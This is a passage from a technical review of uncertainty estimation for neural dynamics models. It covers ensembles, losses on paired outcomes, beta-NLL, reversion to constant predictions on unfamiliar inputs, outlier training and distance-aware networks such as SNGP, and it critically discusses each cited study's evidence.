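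Bayesian inference also retains every function that fits. It gives each candidate function $h$ a probability proportional to $p(h)\,p(\mathcal D\mid h)$, its prior probability times the probability of the data under it. The second factor is the same for two functions that agree on the data, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the prior. Hoarau (2026) notes in *Can we trust our models?* that some ensemble methods approximate this distribution. In an ensemble, the architecture and the random starting parameters act as a prior, even if the engineer never thought of them as one.

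For an ensemble of $B$ probabilistic networks with means $\mu_b$ and variances $\sigma_b^2$, the total variance of a prediction is

$$\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sigma_b^2}_{\text{noise}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}},\qquad \bar\mu=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mu_b .$$

At 3 radians, the straight continuation gives −19.2 and the four-unit network from the previous section gives −22.9. As an ensemble of two, they have a disagreement variance of 3.4, or a standard deviation of 1.85. Within the recorded range, this standard deviation never exceeds about 0.1. If both networks have a noise standard deviation of 0.05, noise contributes only 0.0025 to the total variance at 3 radians.

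However, the noise term consists of variance outputs, which are arbitrary away from the data. A single very large variance could therefore make the noise term much larger than the disagreement. Bounding the variance outputs prevents this.

Chua and colleagues apply the same split to whole rollouts. They start 20 simulated copies of the current state, called particles, and assign each one to a network for the entire rollout. They measure noise as the average variance among particles that share a network, and disagreement as the variance between the networks' particle averages. In another version, each particle switches networks at random at every step, which mixes noise and disagreement. The distinction matters for exploration because a robot that seeks high total variance may keep returning to a state that is only noisy, where it has nothing to learn.

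### When every member makes the same mistake

The two pendulum models have a standard deviation of 1.85 at 3 radians, but their average is wrong by almost 20. Disagreement therefore shows that something is wrong but greatly understates the error. For any ensemble, the members' average squared error about the true value $f^*$ has two parts:

$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\mu_b-f^*)^2=(\bar\mu-f^*)^2+\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

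Here the bias term is about 386 and the disagreement term is about 3.4, so disagreement accounts for less than 1% of the squared error. Hoarau describes an earlier decomposition of epistemic uncertainty that generalises this formula beyond squared error. According to that earlier work, widely used estimators are incomplete because they omit the bias, which can't be calculated without knowing the truth.

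Better training can make the disagreement less informative. If both networks had matched the slope at 1 radian almost perfectly and continued it in a straight line, both would have predicted about −19.2. Their disagreement would have been close to zero, but the error would still have been about 18. Networks with the same architecture often extrapolate in the same way, so their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the prediction is accurate.

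Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong answer within the training data if none of them can represent the true function. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with yes-or-no outcomes whose probability varied both slowly and rapidly along a single input. An ensemble trained on a large dataset predicted the wrong probabilities for inputs near zero, yet its members disagreed little. A Gaussian process classifier with an unsuitable prior failed in the same way. More data makes the ensemble members agree more, because they all converge to the same best approximation.

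They found a similar result on photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what fraction of people would choose each label. An ensemble of eight networks had an average variance of 0.014 (summed over the labels), but its squared error was 0.053. They then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture. The error rose to 0.148, while the ensemble's variance stayed at 0.014.

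This test shows that low disagreement does not guarantee a small error. But the test pictures came from the same distribution as the training data, and the task was to predict human labels, so the test doesn't show how often low disagreement comes with a large error in dynamics models.

### Losses on single outcomes

An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training and prediction, so several research groups have tried to train one network to output its own epistemic uncertainty. For a coin, such a network outputs a distribution $Q$ over $\theta$, the probability of heads, instead of a single value of $\theta$. A wider $Q$ represents more epistemic uncertainty about the coin. The training data, however, contain only heads and tails, not values of $\theta$.

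Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, asked whether minimising a loss on such data can produce the right width. They required that the uncertainty fall with more tosses, never rising on average, and that $Q$ converge to the true probability.

One common approach averages an ordinary loss over $Q$. If the loss is squared error, $y$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and $m$ is the mean of $Q$, then

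$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}\big[(y-\theta)^2\big]=(y-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta).$$

Any spread in $Q$ adds to the loss. After seven heads in ten tosses, the loss is lowest when $Q$ puts all its mass on 0.7, and the same is true after 7,000 heads in 10,000. Theorem 1 of Bengs and colleagues extends this to any convex loss, showing that the minimiser represents complete certainty at every sample size.

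To counter this, some methods add a penalty that favours wide distributions, with a weight $\lambda$. One theorem shows that $Q$ still collapses to a single point if $\lambda$ is too small, and another shows that $Q$ fails to converge to the truth if $\lambda$ is too large. There may be values in between that neither theorem covers, but even there, the amount of uncertainty would depend on the engineer's choice of $\lambda$.

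In simulations of a fair coin, they measured the width of $Q$ on a scale from 0 (a single point) to 9.97 (uniform). With $\lambda=10^{-5}$, the width was 0 at every sample size from 10 to 100,000. After 1,000 tosses, it was 4.87 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 8.19 with $\lambda=10$.

I think the same simulations support the point that $\lambda$ is arbitrary, but not the claim that its influence persists as data accumulate. According to the paper, the influence does not fade because the penalty applies to every toss. But for every $\lambda$ of 0.1 or more, the width fell steadily as the number of tosses grew. The width also depended almost entirely on $\lambda$ divided by the number of tosses. For example, $\lambda=10$ with 100,000 tosses gave 4.87 again. A single penalty for the whole dataset would produce this pattern.

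In Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, the question is whether any other loss could work. If the learner's actual belief is $Q$ and it outputs $\hat Q$, its expected loss is

$$S(\hat Q,Q)=\mathbb E_{p\sim Q}\,\mathbb E_{Y\sim p}\big[L(\hat Q,Y)\big].$$

One learner is certain that a coin is fair, while another is certain that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds. Both assign heads a probability of one half, so any output $\hat Q$ has the same expected loss for both. No loss can therefore make honestly reporting their beliefs the unique best choice for both learners. This applies the equal-loss argument to beliefs rather than functions. Unlike extrapolation, it does not involve unfamiliar inputs, because both learners are considering the same coin.

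The 2023 paper tries to show that losses fail even the weaker requirement that an honest output never do worse than another. Its theorems state that a loss fails if it meets either of two conditions. One condition, which covers losses that rank outputs only by the mean probability they give to the class that occurred, seems too broad in the January 2023 version. With two classes, the squared error of that mean meets the condition, but an honest output never does worse under it. This exception does not help in practice because the loss ignores the width of $Q$.

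The other condition concerns losses that penalise complete certainty. Bengs and colleagues show that the loss of deep evidential regression, a single-network method, meets this condition. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty needs a prior. Their results do not rule out ensembles or other kinds of training data, because they apply only to losses that compare one output with one outcome.

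### Pairs of outcomes

Johnson and colleagues changed the data. They recorded two independent outcomes for each input and trained the model to predict both. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while another has a 90% or a 10% chance of heads and the model cannot tell which. A single toss gives heads with probability 0.5 in both cases, but pairs of tosses have different distributions:

| Outcome of two tosses | Known to be fair | Bias of 90% or 10%, unknown |
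|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Heads, then tails | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Tails, then heads | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Both tails | 0.25 | 0.41 |

A model that treats the second coin as fair now has a higher loss than one that predicts the correlation. This correlation also measures how much the model doesn't know. If $\hat p(y)$ is the predicted probability of outcome $y$, and $\hat p(y\mid y)$ is its predicted probability after the same outcome has already occurred once, the epistemic variance is

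$$\hat V(y)=\hat p(y)\big(\hat p(y\mid y)-\hat p(y)\big).$$

For the second coin, one head raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.82, so $\hat V=0.5\times0.32=0.16$. This equals the squared distance between the true probability and 0.5, which is always $0.4^2$. For the fair coin, the first toss does not change the probability, so $\hat V$ is zero. The researchers describe seeing one answer as cheating, which improves the model's prediction only if it did not already match the true distribution.

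Their Theorem 3.2 is the general result, which relies on calibration. A model is calibrated if, among all the inputs that receive a given prediction, outcomes occur at the predicted rates. If a model is calibrated on pairs, its $\hat V$ equals the average squared error of its probabilities among inputs that receive the same prediction. It follows that, for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the error is at least $\sqrt{\hat V/\beta}$ with probability at most $\beta$. With $\hat V=0.0001$ and $\beta=0.05$, at least 95% of the errors are below 0.045.

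The results on the labelled photographs support the theory. The best model trained on pairs had an average variance of 0.054 and an actual squared error of 0.052. On the harder version of the task, they were 0.153 and 0.150. A simpler network trained on pairs underestimated its error somewhat (a variance of 0.052 against an error of 0.068 on the original task), but by much less than the ensemble did.

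Johnson and colleagues also tested pairs on a small navigation task, in which an agent could take a shortcut across a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The model learned from pairs of expert routes around the same patch, but the patch was visible only half the time. When it was hidden, filtering by the model's epistemic confidence rejected routes across the lake and kept the safe ones around it. The model imitated experts rather than predicting dynamics, but the test shows that pairs can reveal when a model lacks information that affects a decision.

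To use this method on a robot, an engineer would need two outcomes from the same state and action, but a physical robot can rarely return to an exact state as a simulator can. The main theorems also assume discrete outcomes, whereas the next state is usually continuous. Lahlou and colleagues (2021) had already used pairs of continuous outcomes to estimate the noise variance, which is half the average of $(y_1-y_2)^2$. Subtracting the noise variance from the model's squared error leaves the epistemic part. In a noise-free system, the second outcome is identical to the first, so it adds no information.

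### Inputs outside the training distribution

The guarantee for pairs does not cover the pendulum at 3 radians. Calibration is averaged over inputs from the training distribution. If that distribution contains no angles beyond 1 radian, a model can output anything at 3 radians and still be perfectly calibrated. The loss on pairs is also a sum over recorded inputs, so the equal-loss argument applies here too.

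Johnson and colleagues also prove a result that does not require a calibrated model. For yes-or-no outcomes, they use a separate set of pairs to correct any variance estimate, without assuming anything about the true probabilities. But this result also concerns a new input drawn from the same distribution, and they note that its failure rate holds on average over inputs, not for each one.

One of their experiments shows what can happen outside the training distribution. They trained a language model to answer questions about the digits of $\pi$ and used $\hat p(y)/\hat p(y\mid y)$ to measure its confidence. This ratio lies between 0 and 1 for a calibrated model, but it was occasionally about 10,000 or more, usually when the first sampled answer was malformed and unlike any in the training data. The questions were familiar, but training on pairs had still left the model's output unreliable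 for these unfamiliar answers.

Later work has extended the theory without removing this restriction. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) generalises pairs to $k$ outcomes per input and shows that, for some measures of uncertainty, two are enough to separate noise from ignorance. Its guarantee is an average over all the inputs that receive the same prediction. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) writes the separation for yes-or-no outcomes as

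$$\eta(1-\eta)=\mathbb E\big[f^*(X)(1-f^*(X))\mid S=s\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(f^*(X)\mid S=s\big),$$

where $S$ is the model's output, $f^*(X)$ is the true probability at input $X$, and $\eta$ is the average of those probabilities over inputs with output $s$. For the coin of unknown bias, this gives $0.25=0.09+0.16$. The variance in the last term is also over inputs from a given distribution, so an angle with no probability under that distribution does not contribute to it.

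Hoarau proposes a test of epistemic uncertainty that needs only one outcome per input. It groups inputs for which the model outputs the same distribution of predictions, and checks whether the average squared distance between those predictions and the group's observed frequency matches the variance of the distribution. This is weaker than calibration on pairs. Suppose half of a set of coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. A model that outputs exactly 0.5, with no spread, for every coin passes the test because the observed frequency is also 0.5, although the model is wrong by 0.4 about each coin.

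Some methods instead use density or distance to model the training inputs themselves, and treat an input as uncertain when it is unlike them. This adds information that the loss on outcomes does not use. Hoarau objects that the resulting uncertainty may have no upper limit or theoretical justification, although it can still rank predictions sensibly. For the pendulum, such a method could identify 3 radians as less like the training data than 1.5, but the distance alone would not show that the error at 3 radians was 18.

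## Tests of ordinary networks on regression and image data

The equal-loss argument shows that ordinary training does not constrain a network's outputs away from its data, so it takes experiments to find out what those outputs are. The simplest experiments use a network with a single input, so one plot can show the true curve, the data and the predictions.

### A sine and a cubic

For the sine test in the previous section, Chua and colleagues drew the inputs from two intervals, −2π to −π and π to 2π. They added Gaussian noise with variance $0.0225\,|\sin(\tfrac32x+\tfrac{\pi}{8})|$, so the standard deviation varies between 0 and 0.15. The gap between the intervals is one full period of the sine.

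The sine is zero at both edges of the gap, so a network could cross the gap in a flat line at zero and still fit the data. At $\pm\pi/2$, however, it would be wrong by 1, almost seven times the largest noise standard deviation. Chua and colleagues used only two probabilistic networks to keep the plot readable, and the two tended to disagree far from the data. Comparing two networks is a weak way to detect errors, because their disagreement falls to zero wherever their curves cross, no matter how wrong both are there.

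Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, fitted networks to 20 points from the curve $y=x^3$, with added noise of standard deviation 3. They compared four ways to produce an uncertainty band: the spread among five squared-error networks, the variance output of one probabilistic network, the same network with adversarial training (which adds slightly altered inputs chosen to raise the loss), and an ensemble of five probabilistic networks. The learned variance gave a better band than the spread of the squared-error networks, and the ensemble improved the band further, especially away from the data. Like the sine test, this one relies on judging a plot by eye, and does not measure how closely the band follows the error.

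In a second test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a dataset for predicting the release year of songs. They computed 80% intervals from the spread of predictions from five networks trained with squared error. The intervals contained only 20% of the test observations. If the errors were Gaussian, the intervals were about a fifth as wide as they should have been. The spread of predictions leaves out noise in the data, and the test songs came from the same dataset as the training songs. The result therefore shows that disagreement between networks cannot replace a noise estimate, but it is poor evidence about overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

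Chua and colleagues used bootstrap samples, but these made performance worse in the experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who instead trained every network on all the data. They relied on random starting parameters and random data order to make the networks differ.

### How the Gaussian loss can spoil the fit

Learning a variance sometimes makes the mean prediction less accurate. On the Energy benchmark, the five probabilistic networks of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had a root-mean-square error of 2.09, compared with 1.61 for five networks trained on squared error. On the Yacht benchmark, the probabilistic networks were more accurate, with an error of 1.58 compared with 2.78.

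Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found a case where the Gaussian loss fails badly. They trained networks to fit the curve $0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. A network trained with the Gaussian loss still got a large part of the curve wrong after ten million updates. They repeated the test with other optimisers, and no setting brought the typical error below 0.1, ten times the noise standard deviation.

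This happens because the loss gives more weight to points where the predicted variance is low. The gradient that corrects the mean at each point is proportional to $e/\sigma^2$, where $e$ is the prediction error and $\sigma^2$ is the predicted variance. Early in training, the network fits roughly a straight line, and its predicted variance grows to match the remaining error. When it begins to fit one part of the curve, the variance shrinks there, so those points gain weight and the network fits them better still. Suppose the typical error is 0.01 in the well-fitted part and 0.28 elsewhere, and the variance matches the squared error in each part. Each well-fitted point then has almost 800 times the weight of a badly fitted one, and training does little to improve the fit on the rest of the curve.

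The network predicts high variance where the system has almost no noise. That variance is a fair estimate of the error, but in a probabilistic network it represents randomness, which wrongly implies that a better fit is impossible. In data on a sliding object, Seitzer and colleagues found that the ignored transitions were the most important because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions.

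Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

$$L_\beta(w)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lfloor\sigma_n^{2\beta}\big\rfloor\left(\frac{e_n^2}{\sigma_n^2}+\log\sigma_n^2\right).$$

The brackets mean that the gradient calculation treats the factor as a constant. With $\beta=0$ this is the ordinary Gaussian loss, and with $\beta=1$ the mean receives the same gradient as under squared error. At $\beta=0.5$, the 800-fold difference in weight in the example shrinks to 28-fold. Seitzer and colleagues tested the losses on the sliding object and on a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. These are the typical errors on held-out transitions:

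| Loss | Sliding object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.0192 | 0.00163 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 0.00096 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | 0.00103 |

β-NLL changes only the weights of recorded points, so the variance output remains unconstrained elsewhere. *Terminal Matters* (2026), which trains a probabilistic dynamics model for robot planning, names β-NLL as a suitable loss and describes the uncertainty learned this way as mainly aleatoric.

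### Images and the best constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, challenge the view that networks are generally overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. They found that the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to approach a particular constant as the inputs become more unusual. The constant is the best prediction available to a model that ignores its input:

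$$f^*_{\text{const}}=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell(f,y_n).$$

For a classifier, the constant prediction that minimizes the training loss is the frequency of each class in the training data. For squared error it is the average target, and for the Gaussian loss it is the mean and variance of the targets.

The experiments used eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included photographs with added noise, sketches of objects that the networks knew from photographs, skin images from other countries and blurred faces. To measure unfamiliarity, a simple second model learned to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant that it could not separate them, and a score of 1 meant that it separated them perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the constant output with the lowest training loss. This happened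 under all three losses tested: cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), squared error and the Gaussian loss.

Smaller outputs alone could produce the same pattern in a classifier, since equal scores give equal probabilities. The Gaussian results count against that explanation, because the predicted variance went up when Kang and colleagues rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs.

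They also showed that the effect can make decisions safer. In one task, a program gained 1 point for correctly naming the object in a picture, lost 4 for a wrong name and scored 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5. A network trained to predict rewards therefore reverts to values that favour abstaining, and it abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because its best constant prediction is the set of class frequencies, and the frequency of abstaining is zero because it is never the correct label.

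These results are broad evidence of a tendency, but they are averages over whole datasets, so a network could still give confident wrong answers on individual inputs. The Amazon reviews result is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers, to strengthen the shift, kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average output towards the constant.

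### Shrinking features and dominant biases

Each layer of a network multiplies its input features by a weight matrix and adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues found that the features of training inputs lie mostly in the few directions that the weight matrices scale by the largest factors. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie less in those directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal.

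Suppose each of four layers passes on only the part of its input that lies along one direction, and unfamiliar features lie at 60° to that direction at every layer. Each layer halves the signal, so only a sixteenth remains after the fourth. The biases contribute as much as before, so they come to dominate the output. When the researchers set the features at a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the best constant. They saw the signal shrink in networks for digits, small photographs and ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), with and without normalisation layers.

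Their theory covers the simpler case of a two-class deep ReLU classifier with no biases except possibly one in the final layer. It shows that the output becomes small if the features at any layer fall outside a single direction. The measurements support the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs have this effect, but the theory does not prove it. The bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points closest to the decision boundary. It approximates the best constant only if those points have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

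This theory also limits the length of the inputs, which helps to reconcile it with the proof by Hein and colleagues that confidence grows along almost every ray. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so moving outwards along a ray cannot shrink the signal, but changing the input's direction can. The same network could therefore become less confident when a picture is blurred and overconfident when its contrast is increased.

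### Where the reversion fails

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. They altered handwritten digits adversarially, changing the pixels in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss. The outputs for the altered digits were farther from the best constant than the outputs for ordinary digits, and the features were larger at every layer. They suggest that the alteration pushes features into the directions the weights respond to.

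This exception may matter more than the rule for a dynamics model, because a planner also searches for inputs that produce a particular output, namely a high predicted reward. The comparison is inexact, since the planner can adjust only the actions and not every number in the state. But its search could still favour inputs that produce large features, and the network would not revert to a cautious output on those.

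The other exception involved networks that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blurring the faces moved the outputs towards the best constant, but impulse noise (scattered corrupted pixels) moved them away from it and raised the predicted ages. The researchers guessed that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus contain a strong version of a feature the network learned to use, and a faulty sensor on a robot could produce such an input.

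### What reversion would mean for a dynamics model

Kang and colleagues did not test dynamics models, but their definitions imply what one would output if it reverted fully to the best constant prediction. For the pendulum with an angular acceleration of $-10\sin\theta$ and recorded angles spread evenly between −1 and 1 radian, the average acceleration is zero and the variance is 27.3. The best constant prediction under the Gaussian loss is therefore 0 with a standard deviation of 5.2. At 3 radians the true value is −1.4, well within that range. If the noise in the recordings had a standard deviation of 0.05, the predicted standard deviation would have grown about a hundredfold. This increase would be a useful warning, much like a Gaussian process returning to its prior variance.

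The variance bounds used by Chua and colleagues would remove most of this warning, because they would stop the standard deviation from rising much above 0.05 in this example.

Under squared error, the best constant prediction is the average training step, which is zero for symmetrical swings. A network that predicts changes in state and outputs this constant would therefore predict that a pendulum at rest at 3 radians stays there, as an RBF network would far from its data. The acceleration error of 1.4 is much smaller than the straight-line continuation's 17.8, but it could mislead a planner more because the model predicts that balancing near upright takes no effort. The real pendulum would swing through more than a radian within a second.

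If a robot is recorded walking forwards at one metre per second and sampled twenty times a second, its average step is five centimetres forwards. A model that had reverted to this average would predict the same step even with a wall in front of the robot, and nothing in the output would distinguish that prediction from a well-supported one. The model would also predict this step for every action, so a planner would compute almost equal returns for the action sequences it compared. An engineer could check for this, but standard planners do not.

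A network trained to predict the next state directly would revert to predicting the average recorded state. Its predictions would show the pendulum jumping from near upright to hanging in a twentieth of a second, which a simple check on physical limits would catch.

### Few inputs and many

The mechanism behind reversion requires features to turn away from the directions they take on the training data, which they cannot do in a network with one input. If the data run from −1 to 1, an input of 3 lies in the same direction as an input of 1, only farther out. Its feature vector is longer, and the prediction continues in a straight line.

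With more inputs, an unfamiliar direction tends to overlap less with a familiar one. For two random directions in $d$ dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine of the angle between them is $1/\sqrt d$. This is 0.58 for the pendulum's three inputs (angle, angular velocity and torque), which is still a large overlap, and 0.018 for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph. These figures indicate only the trend, because real images are far from random and the directions of intermediate features matter more than those of the inputs.

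Depth may also contribute, because the shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. Some of the networks that Kang and colleagues tested have fifty layers. The dynamics models of Chua and colleagues have three, with 23 inputs for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. This case lies between the pendulum and the photographs, and neither the one-dimensional plots nor the image results establish how such a model behaves far from its training data. *Biased Dreams* (2026) describes a similar contrast in rollouts, where models of joint positions and velocities typically become unstable on unfamiliar inputs, while models with a latent state may be drawn back to familiar regions.

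### Tests on dynamics data

After 100 trials of learning on a cart-pole, Chua and colleagues plotted their ensemble's one-step predictions of the pole's angular velocity. The ensemble's uncertainty was small where most of the data lay and larger at extreme values, where data were scarce. All the plotted transitions came from the training data, so the plot shows that the ensemble is sensitive to sparse data but doesn't test it where data are missing.

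*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) tests calibration more directly. Conformal calibration uses held-out data to resize a model's uncertainty regions until they contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. The test used a robot moving in a plane, with a grid of up to 16,384 combinations of position, velocity and acceleration. One version had no image information, so it could correct the average size of its regions and adjust them to the robot's velocity and action, but it could not enlarge them specifically in unfamiliar places. Its regions were much too large in familiar places and did not always contain the true outcome at the chosen rate in unfamiliar ones.

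*Learning Rarefied Gas Dynamics with Physics-Enforced Neural Networks* (2025) trained five networks to predict the flow of a thin gas and tested them at ten times the speed of sound, outside the training range. The networks disagreed most at the shock wave, where the flow changes abruptly, and agreed closely in other areas. The paper interprets that agreement as high confidence, but the networks were extrapolating everywhere in the flow, and networks of the same design can share an error. They also predict a whole flow field, whereas a dynamics model predicts the effect of an action on a state.

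### Fixed test inputs and a planner's choices

In all these tests, the researchers chose the inputs before they saw the predictions. A planner chooses among inputs by comparing predictions, which makes rare errors much more important. Suppose one action sequence in a hundred has an error that makes it look better than any sequence that works. These errors would barely change an average over test inputs, but a planner that draws 1,000 random sequences will almost certainly draw such a sequence and choose it.

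One-step tests also miss the way errors build up over a rollout.

Large prediction errors can also be harmless. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) compared several predictors in 100 scenes with obstacles. Their position errors varied widely, but paired tests detected no difference in how often the controllers using them succeeded. With 100 scenes and a success rate of about 70%, a difference of a few percentage points could easily go undetected. In another test, without obstacles, the researchers gave the predictors slightly wrong values for the vehicle's mass and thrust. One predictor lost most of its success, although it had done as well as the others with correct values and the physical dynamics had not changed.

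## Tests of single networks altered to report ignorance

An ensemble's extra computation slows planning as well as training. A planner that compares 1,000 sequences of twenty actions needs 20,000 predictions before each move, or 100,000 if all five networks in an ensemble make every prediction. Ensembles are still the usual choice for dynamics models.

The equal-loss argument applies only to losses computed at recorded inputs, so it does not rule out an alternative that takes less computation. An engineer can add other inputs to the loss, or build a network with an output that depends on where the training data lie. Researchers have tested most of these methods on classifiers, and whether the results carry over to dynamics models depends on how the method works.

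### Outliers in the training set

Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU classifiers become certain far from their data, also tried to train the problem away. They mixed noise images with the real ones in equal numbers and penalised confidence on the noise:

$$L(f)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}L_{CE}\big(y_n,f(x_n)\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_Z\Big[\max_k\,\log p_k(Z)\Big].$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $p_k(Z)$ is the probability of class $k$ for a noise image $Z$. The second term is lowest when every class has the same probability. Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and the rest were random pixels. The researchers blurred both kinds and then restored the contrast.

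In a stricter version, called ACET, an optimiser changes each pixel of a noise image by up to 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to find the variant with the highest confidence, and the loss penalises that variant. These are the average confidences of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise images | Noise images with search (ACET) |
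|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other objects) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

With ten classes, 10% is the lowest possible confidence. Neither kind of extra training made the classifier less accurate on CIFAR-10.

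The third row matters most for control. The network trained on plain noise had minimal confidence on fresh noise, but an optimiser could easily find variants on which it was almost certain. A planner searching for high rewards might similarly find inputs on which a dynamics model trained on random outliers is overconfident. ACET withstood a 200-step search in testing, although its training used only 40 steps.

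As the last row shows, training on noise did not lower either version's confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects. A pendulum at 3 radians is more like those photographs than like noise, because it is an ordinary state that is missing from the data.

ACET did not solve the problem far from the data either. On CIFAR-10, noise images typically had to be enlarged 45.3-fold before the network reached 99.9% confidence, up from 8.1-fold without ACET, but on CIFAR-100 9.9-fold was enough. After the researchers projected the enlarged images back into the valid pixel range, the network trained on house numbers was still more than 95% confident on half of them.

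Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed the architecture as well. They added a class for unfamiliar inputs, with the score

$$z_{K+1}(x)=w^\top G(x)^2+b,\qquad w>0,$$

where $G(x)$ is the list of features in the last hidden layer, each of them squared. The ordinary scores are linear in these features, so a squared score overtakes them if the features keep growing. The researchers prove that in a ReLU network, under a mild condition, the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction.

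The theorem does not give the distance at which this happens. Suppose a feature $g$ grows along a ray, an ordinary class has the score $5g$, and the extra class has the score $0.1g^2-10$. The extra class has the higher score only beyond $g\approx52$, and the classifier is almost certain of the ordinary class for most of the distance up to that point. Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images to bring that point closer to the data.

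They set each classifier's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. For noise images enlarged 10,000-fold, the ordinary networks accepted at least 99.4% on all five datasets, and the new method accepted none. On six more realistic test sets, the average acceptance rate for CIFAR-10 was 51.1% with the ordinary network and 6.0% with the new method. But an extra class with an ordinary linear score, trained on the same outliers, did just as well, at 5.7%. The squared features therefore seem to matter mainly far from the training data, while the outlier images account for most of the improvement on the realistic test sets.

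Both methods use one network, and both need example inputs unlike the original training data. Neither paper tests dynamics, but the extra class closely resembles the output imagined earlier for the pendulum, which should be 0 where the model has data and 1 where it does not. Outliers provide the examples labeled 1, which the original data lack. They are easy to generate because the engineer doesn't need to know what happens in those states. For the pendulum's three inputs, random values could cover the whole range.

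The half-cheetah model has 23 inputs, so even a grid with two values per input has over eight million points. Most random combinations of input values would be postures that no planner evaluates, and the model could remain confident in plausible states just outside its data, as the image classifiers did on CIFAR-100.

### Distance from the training data

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, avoid outliers altogether. They start from the worst case, in which the truth about unfamiliar inputs could be anything. They prove that the best policy is then to trust the classifier on familiar inputs and give every class the same probability elsewhere, which requires a measure of how familiar an input is. (An unbounded quantity such as angular velocity has no uniform distribution, so for a dynamics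 model the engineer would have to choose a prior variance instead.)

Their method, SNGP, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. If $h(x)$ is the list of hidden features, the new layer computes

$$\Phi(x)=\sqrt{2/D}\,\cos\big(Wh(x)+b\big),$$

with $D=1024$ and with $W$ and $b$ fixed at random values. The output is a weighted sum of the entries of $\Phi$, and training adjusts the weights. This approximates a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel on the hidden features. The variance of the score for one class is

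$$\Phi(x)^\top\hat\Sigma\,\Phi(x),\qquad \hat\Sigma^{-1}=I+\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n(1-p_n)\,\Phi(x_n)\Phi(x_n)^\top ,$$

where $p_n$ is the predicted probability of that class for training input $x_n$. In regression with noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the factor $p_n(1-p_n)$ would become $1/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.

If an input's features are unlike those of any training input, its variance stays at the prior value, here about 1, as in PILCO's Gaussian process. The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ therefore contains a compressed record of where the training data lay. A separate calculation, rather than gradient descent on the loss, produces this record during the last pass through the data.

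The method works only if the hidden features preserve distance. Suppose the pendulum network's hidden layers clip the angle at 1 radian. That costs nothing on the recorded swings, but 3 radians then has the same features as 1 radian, and the variance at both is equally small. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues use residual blocks, which compute $x+g(x)$, and scale down the weights inside $g$. If $g$ changes by at most $\alpha\le1$ per unit change in its input, then after $B$ blocks

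$$(1-\alpha)^B\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;(1+\alpha)^B\|x-x'\| .$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, a gap of 2 radians remains at least 0.5 wide after two blocks but could shrink to 0.001 after eleven. The guarantee is therefore weak for deep networks, and the evidence for SNGP comes from its experiments.

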